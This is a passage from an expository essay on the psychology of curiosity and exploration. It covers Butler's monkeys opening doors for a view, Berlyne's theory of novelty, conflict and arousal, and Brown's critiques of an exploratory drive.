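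### Was handling itself the reward?

Zviran also reports that the researchers called the third drive "intrinsic motivation", but the title of their paper names a manipulation drive. The confusion is understandable, because the title of Harlow's six-device study describes the monkeys' performance as "intrinsically motivated". But an animal does an intrinsically motivated behaviour for what the activity itself offers, whereas a drive is an internal state that could energise other responses too. In a caption to a photograph of young monkeys working at a lock, the textbook publisher Macmillan instead interprets Harlow's work as showing that arousal is a powerful motive.

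A photograph of a monkey with a lock fits all three descriptions equally well, and inferring a manipulation drive from handling alone would be circular in the way Brown described. Other animals handle things too. Nagel describes a 1966 study in which Glickman and Sroges gave wooden blocks, steel chains, rubber tubing and crumpled paper to zoo animals of over 200 species, which responded with great excitement. She adds that it is hard to separate curiosity from hunger, arousal or fatigue just by watching such behaviour.

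One better test is to vary one of those states on purpose, as Kuba and colleagues did with hunger in octopuses in 2006. The octopuses touched clams more when they were hungry than when they were full, but they explored plastic toys just as eagerly either way. Their interest in the toys therefore did not depend on hunger, at least over the range tested. Comparing assembled with unassembled puzzles could not show this for monkeys, because it varied what they had practised, not how hungry they were.

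In the puzzle experiments, handling the puzzle was both the response and the supposed reward, so a critic could say that monkeys, like babies, simply reach for anything loose and become skilful as a by-product. In 1954 Harlow and Gerald McClearn separated the response from the reward by training monkeys to discriminate between objects when the only reward for a correct choice was the chance to handle something. The monkeys learned to choose correctly. Montgomery and Segall's black-white discrimination experiment, published the following year, did the same with maze exploration as the reward.

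A monkey that was merely restless, or that grabbed anything within reach, would touch the right and wrong objects about equally often. Only a monkey to which handling matters has a reason to learn the difference. Discrimination training also has each animal choose many times, so an experimenter can show convincingly that one monkey has learned, even though results from a few monkeys are weak evidence about the species. A monkey might like the colour or shape of one object from the start. An experimenter could test for that by switching the reward to the other object, as Montgomery did with the arms of his Y-maze.

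Past food rewards are harder to rule out. In many of the standard tests in Harlow's laboratory, a monkey pushed an object aside to find food beneath it. Handling objects could be a secondary reinforcer for a monkey with that history, though a weakening one. A monkey that pulls a part loose also sees the part move, hears it rattle and sees whatever was behind it. Harlow and McClearn's result would look much the same if the monkeys worked for these sights and sounds rather than for the handling itself. To find out, an experimenter has to offer monkeys something they can see but not touch.

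## Would monkeys work just to look at something?

Monkeys would work for hours just to look at something. Robert Butler, who worked with Harlow at Wisconsin, put rhesus monkeys in a closed box and let them push open a small door to look out. They got no food for this and had nothing to take apart, but they learned which door would open and kept opening it. Butler then varied what the monkeys could see and how long they had gone without seeing it, and he did this more neatly than anyone had with puzzles.

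### A colour rule for a view

In the experiment Butler published in 1953, each monkey sat alone in a dimly lit box with opaque walls. One wall had two small doors, one yellow and one blue. The blue door was always unlocked. A monkey that pushed it could look out at the laboratory for about 30 seconds, and this was the only apparent reward. The monkeys learned to open the blue door and ignore the yellow one.

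Butler gave the monkeys two doors, and, as with Harlow and McClearn's objects, restlessness alone would not teach a monkey which one to choose. With a single door, a count of how often the monkeys looked out would have been hard to interpret. A monkey in a small box will push at a loose panel sooner or later because it is restless or wants to get out, so the count would rise whether or not the monkey cared about the view, and an agitated monkey would score higher than a calm one.

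A choice between two doors also has a known baseline, because a monkey that knows nothing about the colours will pick blue about half the time. Luck alone would produce 15 or more blue choices in about 2 of every 100 sets of 20 trials, and 18 or more in about 1 of every 5,000. A simple count of looks can't be checked this way, because nobody knows how often a monkey with no interest in the view would look out.

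The colour was an arbitrary signal, since nothing in a monkey's life would lead it to associate blue with a view. A monkey that already liked blue would prefer the blue door from the first trial, whereas a monkey that was learning would choose it about half the time at first and then more often. The doors also need to change sides between trials, as they ordinarily do in discrimination training. Otherwise a habit of sitting at one end of the box could look like learning.

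But the blue door differed from the yellow one in more than the view. It also moved when a monkey pushed it, and the encyclopaedia article *Stimulation Drives* describes caged mice that overwhelmingly preferred touching a movable lever to touching a fixed one. An open door also lets light into a dim box, and Kish's mice had touched a bar more often when it turned on a dim light. A monkey could therefore have learned the colour rule to move the panel or brighten the box.

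### Changing what is behind the door

Butler and his colleagues could test these explanations by keeping the same door and changing what was behind it. According to a Macmillan caption to a figure from Butler and Harlow's work, a toy train was a strong incentive for a monkey at the door, and a bowl of fruit was a weaker one. A view of other monkeys reliably aroused considerable interest. The door moves the same way whatever is behind it, so if the lighting is also the same, any difference in the monkeys' responses must be due to what they see.

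The fruit did poorly, which is evidence against the idea that monkeys liked to look at things only because sights had accompanied food in the past. If that were the reason, fruit should have been one of the best things to look at. But the result could have other explanations. Monkeys may find it frustrating to see fruit they can't eat, or a moving train may be more interesting to watch than a still bowl of fruit.

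Another experiment used sound, without the door or the light. The experimenters put a monkey in a box in a sound-treated room, with a loudspeaker in the top of the box and a microphone in the room where the colony lived. One lever in the box turned on 12 seconds of sound from the colony, and a second lever did nothing. Every monkey came to prefer the lever that produced the sounds. When the experimenters moved the sounds to the other lever, the monkeys switched levers, just as Montgomery's rats had followed the maze from one arm to the other. A liking for pressing things cannot explain the preference, because the monkeys could press either lever.

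The monkeys would not work for every sight or sound. In a 1958 review, Butler reported that monkeys did not learn to open a door when the view was a large dog, or to work for recordings of a monkey colony in which some of the animals were being molested. These failures are useful controls. Opening the door on the dog still moved a panel and changed the scene, and the dog was alive and presumably unfamiliar. If any change in what a monkey saw were enough to reward it, the monkeys should have learned to open the door to see the dog.

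The obvious explanation is that the dog frightened the monkeys and that fear suppresses curiosity. This explains the result only if there is other evidence of fear. An experimenter who calls a sight interesting when monkeys open the door and frightening when they don't can account for any result, which is the error Brown illustrated with the herding instinct. *Stimulation Drives* concedes that the explanation is somewhat circular, but defends it by noting that the experimenters chose situations they presumed to be frightening by other criteria. That seems a fair presumption for a large dog at close range.

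### Hours of looking

In 1954 Butler and Harlow measured how long monkeys would keep opening a door for a view. Most continued for many hours without letting up. In similar experiments, monkeys held a door open against a spring for several hours a day, day after day, as long as there was something lively to watch.

The monkeys' interest lasted much longer than that of Nissen's rats, which faded within minutes. If a monkey looked for 30 seconds and then waited a minute for its next chance, it could look out 400 times in ten hours. It is hard to explain this interest by an association with past meals, because the association should have weakened over so many looks without food.

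After that many looks, the laboratory was no longer new, but each look still showed the monkey something slightly different because monkeys and people were moving about. By contrast, when monkeys press a lever for a flash of light, which is much the same every time, they press less and less as the session goes on. So the monkeys' persistence probably depended on the changing scene, and is not evidence that they would look at anything indefinitely.

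Persistence also doesn't show how strong the motive was. A monkey in an empty box has little else to do, and pushing a door takes almost no effort, whereas the rats on the Columbia grid had to take a shock each time. To compare looking with eating, an experimenter would have to make the monkey choose between them, or increase the effort required for each until the monkey gave up.

### Hours without looking

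In 1957 Butler varied the strength of the exploratory drive he proposed, which Nissen had never done with his. He kept monkeys in an empty, lit box for two, four or eight hours with no chance to look out, then unlocked a small door through which they could see a colony of monkeys. The longer a monkey had gone without a view, the more often it opened the door.

This gave the supposed drive the kind of independent support that Brown asked for. It also suggests what might first move the monkey to act, since a view it has not yet seen cannot do that. Because the box was lit, the monkeys had gone without things to look at rather than without light.

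The monkeys had also gone without company during their eight hours in an empty box, and the view was of other monkeys. A lonely monkey would open the door more often whether or not it was curious, and one that disliked confinement might do the same. Butler could have separated some of these explanations by letting half the monkeys watch a changing scene with no animals in it during confinement. If those monkeys then opened the door as often as the others, they had probably missed company more than things to see.

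In another experiment the reward was a flash of light, which offers no company. Monkeys spent up to eight hours in the dark, and the longer they had been there, the more often they pressed a lever that produced the flash. Presses on a single lever have the same weakness as a count of looks, because a monkey that is restless after hours in the dark may press more whatever the lever does. But other findings make it less likely that restlessness is the whole explanation. Animals press less for light when their box is already well lit or when they have just been exposed to an irregularly flashing light. Rats that control their cage lighting give themselves nearly the same amount of light each day.

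So the response rises with deprivation and falls with exposure, much as eating does. Because of these parallels, *Stimulation Drives* puts the need for illumination in the same category as the basic bodily needs. The evidence doesn't go that far, because nobody had shown that depriving an animal of light or something to look at harms it in a way comparable to starvation. The experiments support a drive, in the sense of a state that varies with deprivation, but they don't identify a need behind it, which Hull's original account required.

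Some animals in these studies, which had spent their first months with little or no vision, pressed for light at a very high rate, although they had never seen anything that light could remind them of. This is strong evidence against the idea that animals find light rewarding because they have learned to associate it with food. It is weaker evidence about ordinary animals, because months without sight may change much more than an animal's appetite for light. But infant monkeys reared with normal vision will also work a lever to see objects outside their quarters by two or three months of age. At that age they have had less time to learn to look from past rewards, though they have already nursed many times with their eyes open.

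### Pressing a bar for a view

In Butler's box, the monkey saw out by pushing the door, so the response and the reward were parts of one movement. Moon (1961), in *Visual exploration as reinforcement of conditioned bar-pressing responses of monkeys*, separated them by using a bar, which does not stand between the monkey and the view. Bar-pressing was the standard measure in experiments with food, so using it for a view makes the two kinds of reward easier to compare.

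Moon published in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, which followers of Skinner had founded three years earlier. In Skinner's terms, the view was a reinforcer. That description is accurate, but it doesn't explain why some views reinforce behavior and others don't.

### Interest and pleasure

A monkey might want to look at something because it can learn a lot from it, or because it enjoys the sight. Humphrey (1972), in *'Interest' and 'pleasure'*, tried to separate the two motives in rhesus monkeys. He pointed out that psychologists had mostly neglected the distinction because it is so hard to test. If an animal prefers one picture to another, the experimenter can't tell why from the preference alone.

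Humphrey's monkeys held down a button to see plain fields of coloured light, photographs or films, and he compared how long they chose to look at each of two displays. Because they got two peanuts in every rest period, the food could have kept them willing to take part but could hardly have taught them to prefer one display to another.

The monkeys had strong and consistent preferences, which Humphrey explained by two independent factors. One was interest, which depended largely on how much information a picture contained. The other was pleasure or displeasure, which depended on qualities such as colour and brightness. If a picture did not change, the monkeys' interest in it faded quickly, but their pleasure or displeasure stayed the same.

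Humphrey also tested interest against pleasantness. The monkeys disliked red light, so he gave them a choice between a film shown in red and a plain white field. They preferred the film. On his account, the preference should reverse if the film stops on a single frame, because interest in the frame would fade while the dislike of red remained.

The reasoning here could also be circular. If "interest" just meant whatever part of a preference fades, finding that interest fades would not be a discovery. Humphrey answered with a quantitative model built on the two factors, which he reported could predict the monkeys' choices in a variety of situations with great accuracy. A model that predicts choices between new pairs of pictures does more than relabel the choices it was built from.

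Almost any view is attractive from a dim box like Butler's, whether for its content or its light. A monkey might open the door to see what the others are doing, or because the room outside is brighter. Its persistence suggests interest, since the scene kept changing, but pleasure in a bright room would not fade either. The monkeys' refusal to look at the dog is evidence that brightness was not enough, and so is the difference in their responses to the train and the fruit, if both were equally well lit.

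The choice of measure also matters. When monkeys could choose between two films with the same content, they looked at each about equally often, but watched for longer when a film was in better focus, brighter, in colour, the right way up or running at normal speed. An experimenter who counted only looks, as one counts door openings, would have concluded that the monkeys had no preference. Viewing time still reflects both of Humphrey's factors, because focus affects how much a monkey can make out, while brightness may just be pleasant.

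A monkey that works to look at something may not be trying to learn about it. *Stimulation Drives* argues that curiosity implies a motive to find out about the world, whereas an animal drawn to changing sights may learn about them only as a by-product. The article therefore refers to a drive for stimulation and for changes in stimulation. A monkey would learn Butler's colour rule equally well for information or for something to watch, so his result doesn't distinguish the two motives. Humphrey's results lean towards information, because he linked the monkeys' interest to what a picture contains, but he measured what they looked at and not what they learned.

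In *The reaction of monkeys to 'fearsome' pictures*, Humphrey and Keeble (1974) let monkeys look at a picture that aroused both interest and fear. At first the monkeys chose to look at it, and they avoided it only after their interest had faded. Butler's monkeys would not work to see the dog at all, perhaps because a live dog at close range is much more frightening than a picture.

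## What did Berlyne mean by curiosity?

Daniel Berlyne came to use "curiosity" for the discomfort an animal or a person feels when they lack information, which leads them to inspect whatever might supply it. On this definition, some exploration does not come from curiosity. A monkey may keep opening a door because its box is dull, without wanting to find out anything in particular.

Berlyne began his research on exploration in 1947, according to the opening of his book *Conflict, arousal, and curiosity* (1960), and at first he tried to fit his findings into Hull's theory. By 1966 his own theory differed greatly from Hull's. *Curiosidad y Exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish translation of his 1966 article in *Science*, describes this later theory and the experiments behind it.

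### A drive with no need behind it

Between 1950 and 1955, Berlyne treated curiosity much as Hull had treated hunger. A novel stimulus arouses a drive, which makes the animal approach the stimulus and sniff, handle or look at it. The drive falls as the animal inspects the stimulus, and this reinforces whatever response brought the animal to it. If a lever uncovers an unfamiliar object, for example, the animal should learn to press the lever.

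All of this follows Hull's theory. Reinforcement is still drive reduction, and Berlyne identifies the drive that exploration reduces. The only difference is that Berlyne's drive starts with a stimulus outside the animal instead of a bodily need.

He also borrowed Hull's account of why a response dies out when its reward stops. Hull attributed this to a temporary reluctance to repeat the response, which rest removes, and a learned reluctance, which remains after rest. If curiosity works the same way, interest in an object should fade while the animal inspects it, return after a rest, and return less fully each time. Berlyne reported this pattern in rats. When an experimenter puts a rat back into the same place on several days, its exploration revives a little less each time. Brown noticed that the parallel is imperfect, because a rat stops pressing a lever for food when the food no longer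 comes, but stops exploring an object while the object is still there.

Brown thought this was the most carefully constructed theory of exploration available, but he objected that Berlyne's drive directs behaviour, whereas Hull's drive, D, only energises it. If a rat near a strange object is more inclined to groom itself than to approach, a rise in D makes it groom more vigorously. To explain why the rat approaches the object, Berlyne needed a drive that strengthens approach but not grooming.

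Brown acknowledged that approaching may often be the strongest tendency anyway, since a rat at the dead end of a maze can only go forward. This could explain what rats do in mazes, but not why a monkey that could sit anywhere in its cage goes to the puzzle. Berlyne's later work suggests a better explanation. Pavlov had found that a dog stops what it is doing and turns its eyes, head and body towards anything unexpected. If animals have an inborn reaction of this kind, it determines where they direct their activity, and a general drive has to supply only the energy.

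The early theory also has trouble explaining why an animal seeks novelty, since a view that Butler's monkeys had not yet seen could not arouse their curiosity. And if the reward comes from reducing an unpleasant drive, an animal would do best to avoid novel things, just as it gains nothing by making itself hungry.

### Curiosity and boredom

Berlyne distinguished two kinds of exploration. In specific exploration, an animal has some information about a thing, is uneasy about what is missing, and inspects the source that can supply it, as when a rat sniffs at a block that has appeared in its cage. In diversive exploration, an animal seeks stimulation from any source that offers about the right amount of novelty, surprise or variety. Berlyne put Butler's monkeys in the diversive category, along with rats that alternate between the arms of a maze. Diversive exploration seemed to him to have causes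 unrelated to curiosity.

Berlyne argued that the nervous systems of higher animals are built to handle a certain amount of stimulation. Too much overwhelms them, but long periods in monotonous surroundings also impair various psychological functions. This dependence on stimulation comes closer to a need than anything in the early theory, although the harm is to performance rather than survival.

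Berlyne also showed the difference between the two kinds of exploration in people. He showed them two patterns, one more complex than the other, and let them choose which to see again. People who had seen the patterns for a second or less tended to choose the more complex one, while those who had seen them for three seconds or more tended to choose the simpler one. A fixed preference for complexity or simplicity could not produce this reversal. Berlyne reasoned that a brief look leaves people curious, especially about the complex pattern, whereas after a longer look they choose the pattern they like better.

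Another of Berlyne's distinctions, from 1954, is between perceptual and epistemic curiosity. Novel stimuli arouse perceptual curiosity, which leads an animal to inspect them, as when a dog turns towards an unfamiliar sound. Epistemic curiosity, which he applied mainly to humans, is the desire for knowledge, as when someone looks up who wrote a line of verse. By knowledge he meant information that someone stores as ideas and can use to guide later behaviour, so thinking about a problem could be enough to satisfy epistemic curiosity.

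Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, ranked Berlyne among the most important figures in the field but preferred not to build on a taxonomy. An observer often cannot tell why an animal seeks information. Butler's monkey, they pointed out, may suppose that a view of its surroundings will be useful. They suggested asking the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about any information-seeking behaviour: what it is for, how it evolved, what mechanism produces it and how it develops.

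Their complaint applies mostly to the distinction between seeking information for its own sake and seeking it for gain. It affects the distinction between specific and diversive exploration less, because an experimenter can separate the two by varying how much a subject has already seen. The distinction between perceptual and epistemic curiosity is weaker. Blodgett's unfed rats stored information about blind alleys and used it days later, which is much of what Berlyne meant by knowledge. Only the requirement that the information take the form of ideas excludes the rats from epistemic curiosity, and that requirement is hard to test in rats.

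### Novelty, surprise and conflict

Berlyne needed a name for the properties that arouse curiosity. He called them collative variables, because each depends on collating, or comparing, one thing with another. For instance:

- novelty: a wooden block in a cage that held none yesterday;
- surprisingness: a buzzer at a moment when a light has always come on;
- complexity: a chequerboard of 24 by 24 squares, compared with one of 2 by 2;
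- incongruity: a drawing of a bird with four legs.

Berlyne distinguished these from physical properties, such as brightness, and from properties that matter for survival, such as the smell of food. A lamp's novelty, unlike the light it gives out, depends on what the onlooker has seen before. To vary novelty, an experimenter therefore has to control what the subject has already seen, and critics complained that few had measured novelty independently of the exploring it was supposed to cause.

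In an experiment published in 1958, Berlyne made one drawing familiar to people during the test itself. He showed them pairs of animal drawings in ten trials of ten seconds, with 20 seconds between trials. One side always held the same drawing, and the other held a new one each time. The repeated drawing was on the left for half the people and on the right for the other half, so a habit of looking to one side could not explain the result. An observer who did not know which drawings were showing recorded where people looked. Over the ten trials, people spent less and less time looking at the repeated drawing and more looking at the new ones. Stimulus satiation would explain this just as well, as it would for rats that alternate between two arms of a maze.

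In the 1960 book, Berlyne proposed that all collative variables work through conflict. A four-legged bird prompts two incompatible reactions, one suited to birds and one to four-legged animals, and an unidentifiable object may prompt many. An animal that has to act must settle on one reaction, and information about the object can determine which. This gave curiosity a plausible function without tying it to food or injury. It also explained why animals sometimes flee from strange things, since running away can end the conflict too.

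If uncertainty is unpleasant, ending it should reinforce a response. Berlyne tested this by showing people a blurred picture and letting them press a key to replace it. A clear version of the same picture seemed to reward them more than a clear picture of something else, even though the other picture was newer to them. The reward was greatest when the first picture was moderately blurred, so that people could make something out but not recognise it. Berlyne described these results as preliminary.

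### Who wrote the quotation?

Berlyne could vary uncertainty more exactly when he studied epistemic curiosity. He gave people literary quotations, each followed by two or three possible authors. Beside each name was a number, supposedly showing how many of 100 schoolteachers had picked that author. People were more curious when there were three names than two, and when the numbers were more evenly split among the names.

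Information theory combines the two effects in a single measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of teachers who chose each author, the sum runs over the authors, and the result is in bits. If 100 teachers split evenly between two authors, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If they split 90 to 10, it is 0.47 bits. Three authors with equal support give 1.58 bits.

Both results therefore fit the idea that curiosity rises with uncertainty. A sharper test would use cases where the option with more names has less uncertainty. Three authors backed by 80, 10 and 10 teachers give 0.92 bits of uncertainty, slightly less than the 1 bit given by two authors with equal support. People should be a little more curious about the two authors if curiosity depends on uncertainty, but more curious about the three if it depends on the length of the list.

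Berlyne tested his conflict theory more severely in an experiment with questions about invertebrates, where his prediction was less obvious. He asked people to mark the questions whose answers they most wanted. They chose questions about the more familiar animals, questions that surprised them, and questions that credited a species with a quality it seemed unlikely to have. Berlyne had predicted the preference for familiar animals because he thought a familiar idea brings more and stronger associations to mind, and so more that can conflict. If people were simply most curious about what they knew least, they should have favoured the obscure animals.

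### A noisy room and a stimulant

Berlyne connected conflict to the body through arousal, meaning how awake, alert or excited an animal is. Physiologists can estimate arousal from brain waves, muscle tension, pupil size and the electrical properties of the skin. In his laboratory, people's skin responses weakened when a picture was repeated and grew stronger with surprise, complexity, incongruity and conflict. This was the kind of evidence Brown had asked for, because it did not depend on how long people looked. Berlyne thought arousal might prove to be the same thing as drive, which would let psychologists measure drive more directly, but he did not claim that anyone had shown this.

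Berlyne's most interesting experiment on rats came about by accident. He had to house some of the rats next to a room full of noisy counting equipment, and then found a quieter room for the rest. The experiment lasted eight days. On odd days, each rat spent half an hour in a box without bars, where it became familiar with either a brightening light or a buzzer that came on once a minute. Two bars then appeared for 15 minutes, and pressing a bar produced one second of either the familiar stimulus or the other, novel one. On even days, the rats had the bars for 15 minutes, but pressing them did nothing.

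The rats from the quiet room pressed more for the novel stimulus, and those from the noisy room pressed more for the familiar one. Berlyne had not expected this. He supposed that noise raises a rat's arousal and that a stimulus raises it further, by a larger amount if the stimulus is novel or the rat is already aroused. In his explanation, a stimulus rewards the rat most when the increase is moderate.

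Suppose the ideal increase in arousal is 5 units. In a calm rat, a familiar light raises arousal by 2 and a novel light by 5, so the novel light is the better reward. If noise adds 3 to each increase, the familiar light raises arousal by 5 and the novel one by 8, so the familiar light becomes the better reward.

Any explanation devised after an experiment can be made to fit the results, so Berlyne tried to produce the same reversal on purpose. He injected some rats with methamphetamine, a stimulant, and others with salt water, and rewarded their presses with changes in the light. The table gives the average number of presses in 15 minutes.

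| Change in light | Training, stimulant | Training, salt water | Test, stimulant | Test, salt water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9.0 | 4.8 | 13.9 | 4.8 |
| Novel | 3.9 | 11.7 | 6.5 | 10.7 |

The drugged rats pressed less than the others for the novel light, so the drug did not simply make them more active. Berlyne had predicted this crossing pattern, which makes the result much stronger evidence than the accidental finding that suggested the prediction. The theory might also explain why Montgomery's hungry and thirsty rats explored less, if hunger and thirst had already raised their arousal.

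But the experiment compared only two levels of novelty, so it did not trace the curve that the explanation assumes. A preference for the familiar also need not reflect too much arousal, because the drug may have made a new flash frightening. The psychologist Alice Sheldon (1969) argued that nobody had yet directly tested whether animals seek novelty up to an optimal level and withdraw beyond it. She wrote that one reason was the lack of methods for manipulating novelty.

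### Does interest peak at an intermediate level?

Berlyne's own evidence for a peak came mostly from studies of looking time. Adults looked longer at the more complex of two fairly simple patterns, but with much more elaborate patterns, looking time rose with complexity to a maximum and then fell. The level of complexity at which it peaked varied a good deal between individuals and groups.

Studies of infants at first seemed to conflict. In one of Berlyne's experiments, babies between three and nine months old tended to look first at patterns with more internal structure, but Hershenson found that newborns looked longer at a chequerboard of 2 by 2 squares than at finer ones. Brennan, Ames and Moore resolved the conflict in 1966 by showing that the preferred complexity increases with age. Eight-week-old babies preferred a moderately fine chequerboard, and 20-week-old babies preferred 24 by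 24. The younger babies could tell the finest board from plain grey, so poor eyesight did not explain their choice.

A peak that moves with age, mood and experience is hard to refute. If people prefer the most complex pattern on offer, a defender can say that none of the patterns was complex enough to reach the peak, and if they prefer the simplest, that all of them were past it. The claim becomes testable when researchers specify the position of the peak beforehand, or predict which way it will move, as Berlyne did with the stimulant.

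Researchers have also meant different things by "intermediate". Kidd and Hayden describe a 1976 study by Kinney and Kagan in which infants attended most to sounds moderately different from those they knew. They also describe a 2009 study by Kang and colleagues in which people were most curious about trivia questions when they had some idea of the answer but were unsure of it. People would pay for an answer they could have had free after the session.

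Curiosity could rise with uncertainty over a small range and fall over a larger one. That would reconcile the trivia result with the quotations experiment, where more uncertainty meant more curiosity. Choosing among three named authors involves far fewer possibilities than having no clue to a trivia answer. Berlyne mentioned signs that people search for less information when uncertainty and the stakes become very high.

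Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, derived both patterns from one assumption, that curiosity directs people to whatever will most increase the usefulness of what they know. Suppose that someone has met thing k on h occasions. Their confidence that they know how to respond to it is

c = 1 − e^(−γh),

where γ is how quickly they learn about it. The value of everything they know is the sum of p × c over all things, where p is the chance of meeting each thing in future. Curiosity about k is the gain in that value from a little more exposure to k, or

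p × γ × e^(−γh).

If p does not depend on past encounters, this falls steadily as h rises, so novel things are the most interesting. But if things that were common in the past will also be common in future, p rises in proportion to h, and curiosity varies as

h × γ × e^(−γh).

This expression is zero for something never met before, because it is unlikely to turn up again, and close to zero for something already well known. It is highest when h = 1/γ. The table uses γ = 0.5 and leaves out constants, so values can be compared only within a column.

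| Past encounters | Confidence | Curiosity if the past is no guide | Curiosity if common things stay common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 63% | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 98% | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Dubey and Griffiths illustrate the difference with the weather. Someone who lives in San Francisco is normally more curious about the forecast there than about the one in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If they are about to move to Kakamega for a job, their past experience is a poor guide to what they will need to know, and they become more curious about the unfamiliar town.

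They also tested the model on people. In one condition the chance of meeting an item again depended on confidence, and in the other it did not. They report that the results confirmed the predictions, which matters because a theory that permits both patterns explains little unless it predicts which will occur. Their model describes what a good learner should want to know, while Berlyne's theory describes a mechanism that might make an animal want to know it. The model does not address whether curiosity feels unpleasant or works through conflict and arousal.

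Theories in which curiosity peaks at an intermediate level of confidence can put that peak in different places. Their formula puts it at 63 per cent confidence, while their version of an older formula from the economist George Loewenstein, −c log c, puts it at 37 per cent. According to Nagel, most people's curiosity about trivia peaks near the midpoint, which matches neither formula exactly. People's reports of their own confidence may be too rough to show which formula is more accurate.

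Recent work treats the peak as one pattern among several. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study that cites Berlyne's 1966 article, introduces curiosity with findings that mostly show a preference for more novelty or surprise. Babies would rather play with a toy car that seemed to pass through a wall than with an ordinary toy, and monkeys look longer at pictures they have not seen before. Neither finding counts against a peak, because each compares only two levels. A test for a peak needs at least three levels and a reason, given in advance, to expect the strongest preference at the middle one.

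## Could fear, confinement or past rewards explain the results?

Fear, confinement and past rewards could explain some of the results, but no single one explains them all. Judson Brown made the most careful case against an exploratory drive in the last chapter of *The Motivation of Behavior*. He accepted that animals approach things of no biological use and that monkeys learn new responses when rewarded with a view. But he thought it far from certain that these facts required a special drive, because no experiment had completely ruled out the possibility that the behavior was reinforced by a fall in some ordinary drive, such as anxiety. Published experiments had already answered some of his objections, but others were still unanswered.

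### Naming a drive after the behaviour

Psychologists had proposed exploratory, manipulation and curiosity drives, each named after what the animals did. Brown complained that they proposed a drive only after seeing the behaviour. If an animal approached a strange object, they credited it with curiosity, and if it stayed away, with fear. Montgomery's rats, for example, readily explored enclosed mazes, but in 1955 he found that rats resisted leaving their home cage to explore an elevated runway. Calling the maze interesting and the runway frightening describes this difference without explaining it.

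Berlyne had pointed out that whether an animal counted as exploring depended on where it was. A rat that ran down an alley and sniffed at an object there counted, but one that stayed in the starting compartment and sniffed at the walls did not, because it had not gone anywhere. Movement also doesn't show the motive, since a rat that crosses a box may like the look of the far end, dislike the near end, or simply have become more active.

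Skinner didn't think it was circular to define a reinforcer by its effect, since some stimuli turn out to have the effect and others don't. By that standard, Butler made a real discovery when he found that monkeys would learn to open a door to see the laboratory but not to see a large dog. Saying that a monkey has an exploratory drive is a further claim about its state before it acts, so it needs evidence from before it acts. Butler supplied some by showing that monkeys opened the door more often the longer they had gone without a view.

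Explaining the results by fear also requires independent evidence of fear. Brown reports that when experimenters repeatedly presented objects that animals at first avoided, exploration sometimes rose and then fell. The usual interpretation was that fear wore off first and novelty later. A theorist who can adjust both processes can fit almost any curve, so this interpretation needs a separate sign of fear that falls while exploration is still rising. One candidate was the number of droppings a rat leaves, which psychologists had used to measure fear since the 1930s.

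### How new is a block of wood?

Brown asked whether a wooden block is really novel to a laboratory rat. Manufacturers often pressed rat food into rectangular pellets about the colour of natural wood, so a rat that approaches a block and sniffs it may be doing what it has learned to do with food. More broadly, Brown objected that experimenters seldom measured an object's novelty except by how much the animals explored it. If "novel" just means "whatever rats explore", the statement that rats explore novel things is true by definition.

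Making each object novel for some animals and familiar for others solves both problems. Suppose an experimenter lets half the rats get used to a wooden block and the other half to a rubber ring, then offers every rat both objects. If the block attracts rats because it looks like food, both groups should prefer it. If novelty attracts them, each group should prefer the object that is new to it.

Berlyne's experiment beside the noisy room used this design, with a light and a buzzer instead of the block and the ring. The quiet-room rats preferred whichever was new. Neither stimulus looks like a food pellet. Berlyne also knew what each rat had met before, so he could define novelty independently of the pressing.

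Sheldon (1969), in *Preference for Familiar Versus Novel Stimuli*, put rats in a strange environment where they could approach either a familiar stimulus or a comparable novel one. The rats preferred the familiar stimulus at first, and the novel one once they were used to the surroundings. When she then increased the amount of novel stimulation, their preference tended to shift back toward the familiar one. She could find that rats sometimes avoid novelty only because she had decided in advance which stimulus was novel.

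Her result gives some support to Brown's suspicions about anxiety, since a frightened rat might well seek something it knows. But anxiety about the strange place can't easily explain why the rats turned to the novel stimulus once they were used to the place.

Another way to test whether rats explore objects because they resemble food would be to rear them on liquid or powdered food, so that they would not associate solid objects with eating. Brown cites no one who had done this. An easier test is to make the rats hungry, which should increase their interest in anything that resembles food. Montgomery found that hungry rats explored his mazes less, but the mazes contained few objects that a rat could have mistaken for food.

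### Anticipating food

Past rewards can affect an animal in another way, which Hull and Kenneth Spence described in 1951. When a rat approaches a place where it has often eaten, it starts to make slight, partial eating responses, such as salivating. On their account, these anticipations raise its motivation before it reaches the food. Spence added this increment, K, to Hull's drive, D:

E = (D + K) × H

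Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rat has eaten its fill, so that D is 0, and that its habit strength for running down an alley is 0.5. In Hull's 1943 theory it should not run. But if the alley reminds it of past meals and K is 20, its tendency to run is

(0 + 20) × 0.5 = 10.

Exploration by a fed rat is therefore weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears, because critics must also show that nothing in the apparatus reminds the rat of food.

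Brown thought that Harlow should have considered this mechanism before concluding that outside stimuli arouse drives of their own. But he conceded that it cannot explain why animals approach truly new things, because they have had no chance to learn what to anticipate. Repeated encounters also reduce interest in a new object, whereas repeated meals in a place increase the anticipation of food there.

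Past rewards and curiosity can also operate together. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (2016) describes monkeys that searched for and looked at cues that predicted a reward, although looking did not earn them the reward. The researchers compared the monkeys with computer simulations of learning and concluded that the animals wanted both to reduce uncertainty and to see cues associated with reward. Because these cues predicted rewards, the study doesn't show how much past rewards contribute when a monkey looks at something that has never predicted any.

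### What makes a monkey open the door?

Butler and Harlow held that outside stimuli arouse a drive to explore by looking. Brown objected that a view the monkey has not yet seen cannot be what makes it push the door. He suggested several other things that might move it:

- it has gone for some time with little to see;
- it can hear other monkeys and people outside;
- it is anxious about being shut in;
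- it has learned to anticipate looking out, as a rat learns to anticipate food.

An experimenter could test the effect of sounds by playing a steady masking noise to half the monkeys, but Brown cites no such test. Brown's suggestion is plausible because monkeys chose a lever that let them hear their colony, but that doesn't show that sounds made Butler's monkeys push the door.

Anticipation can explain only later pushes, since a monkey has to look out before it can learn to expect a view. Even then, looking out must be rewarding, which is what Harlow was trying to show. The first push needs no special motive, because monkeys push at loose panels anyway. Brown's objection therefore weakens Butler and Harlow's account of when the drive arises, but not the evidence that a view can reinforce a response.

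### Relief from the box

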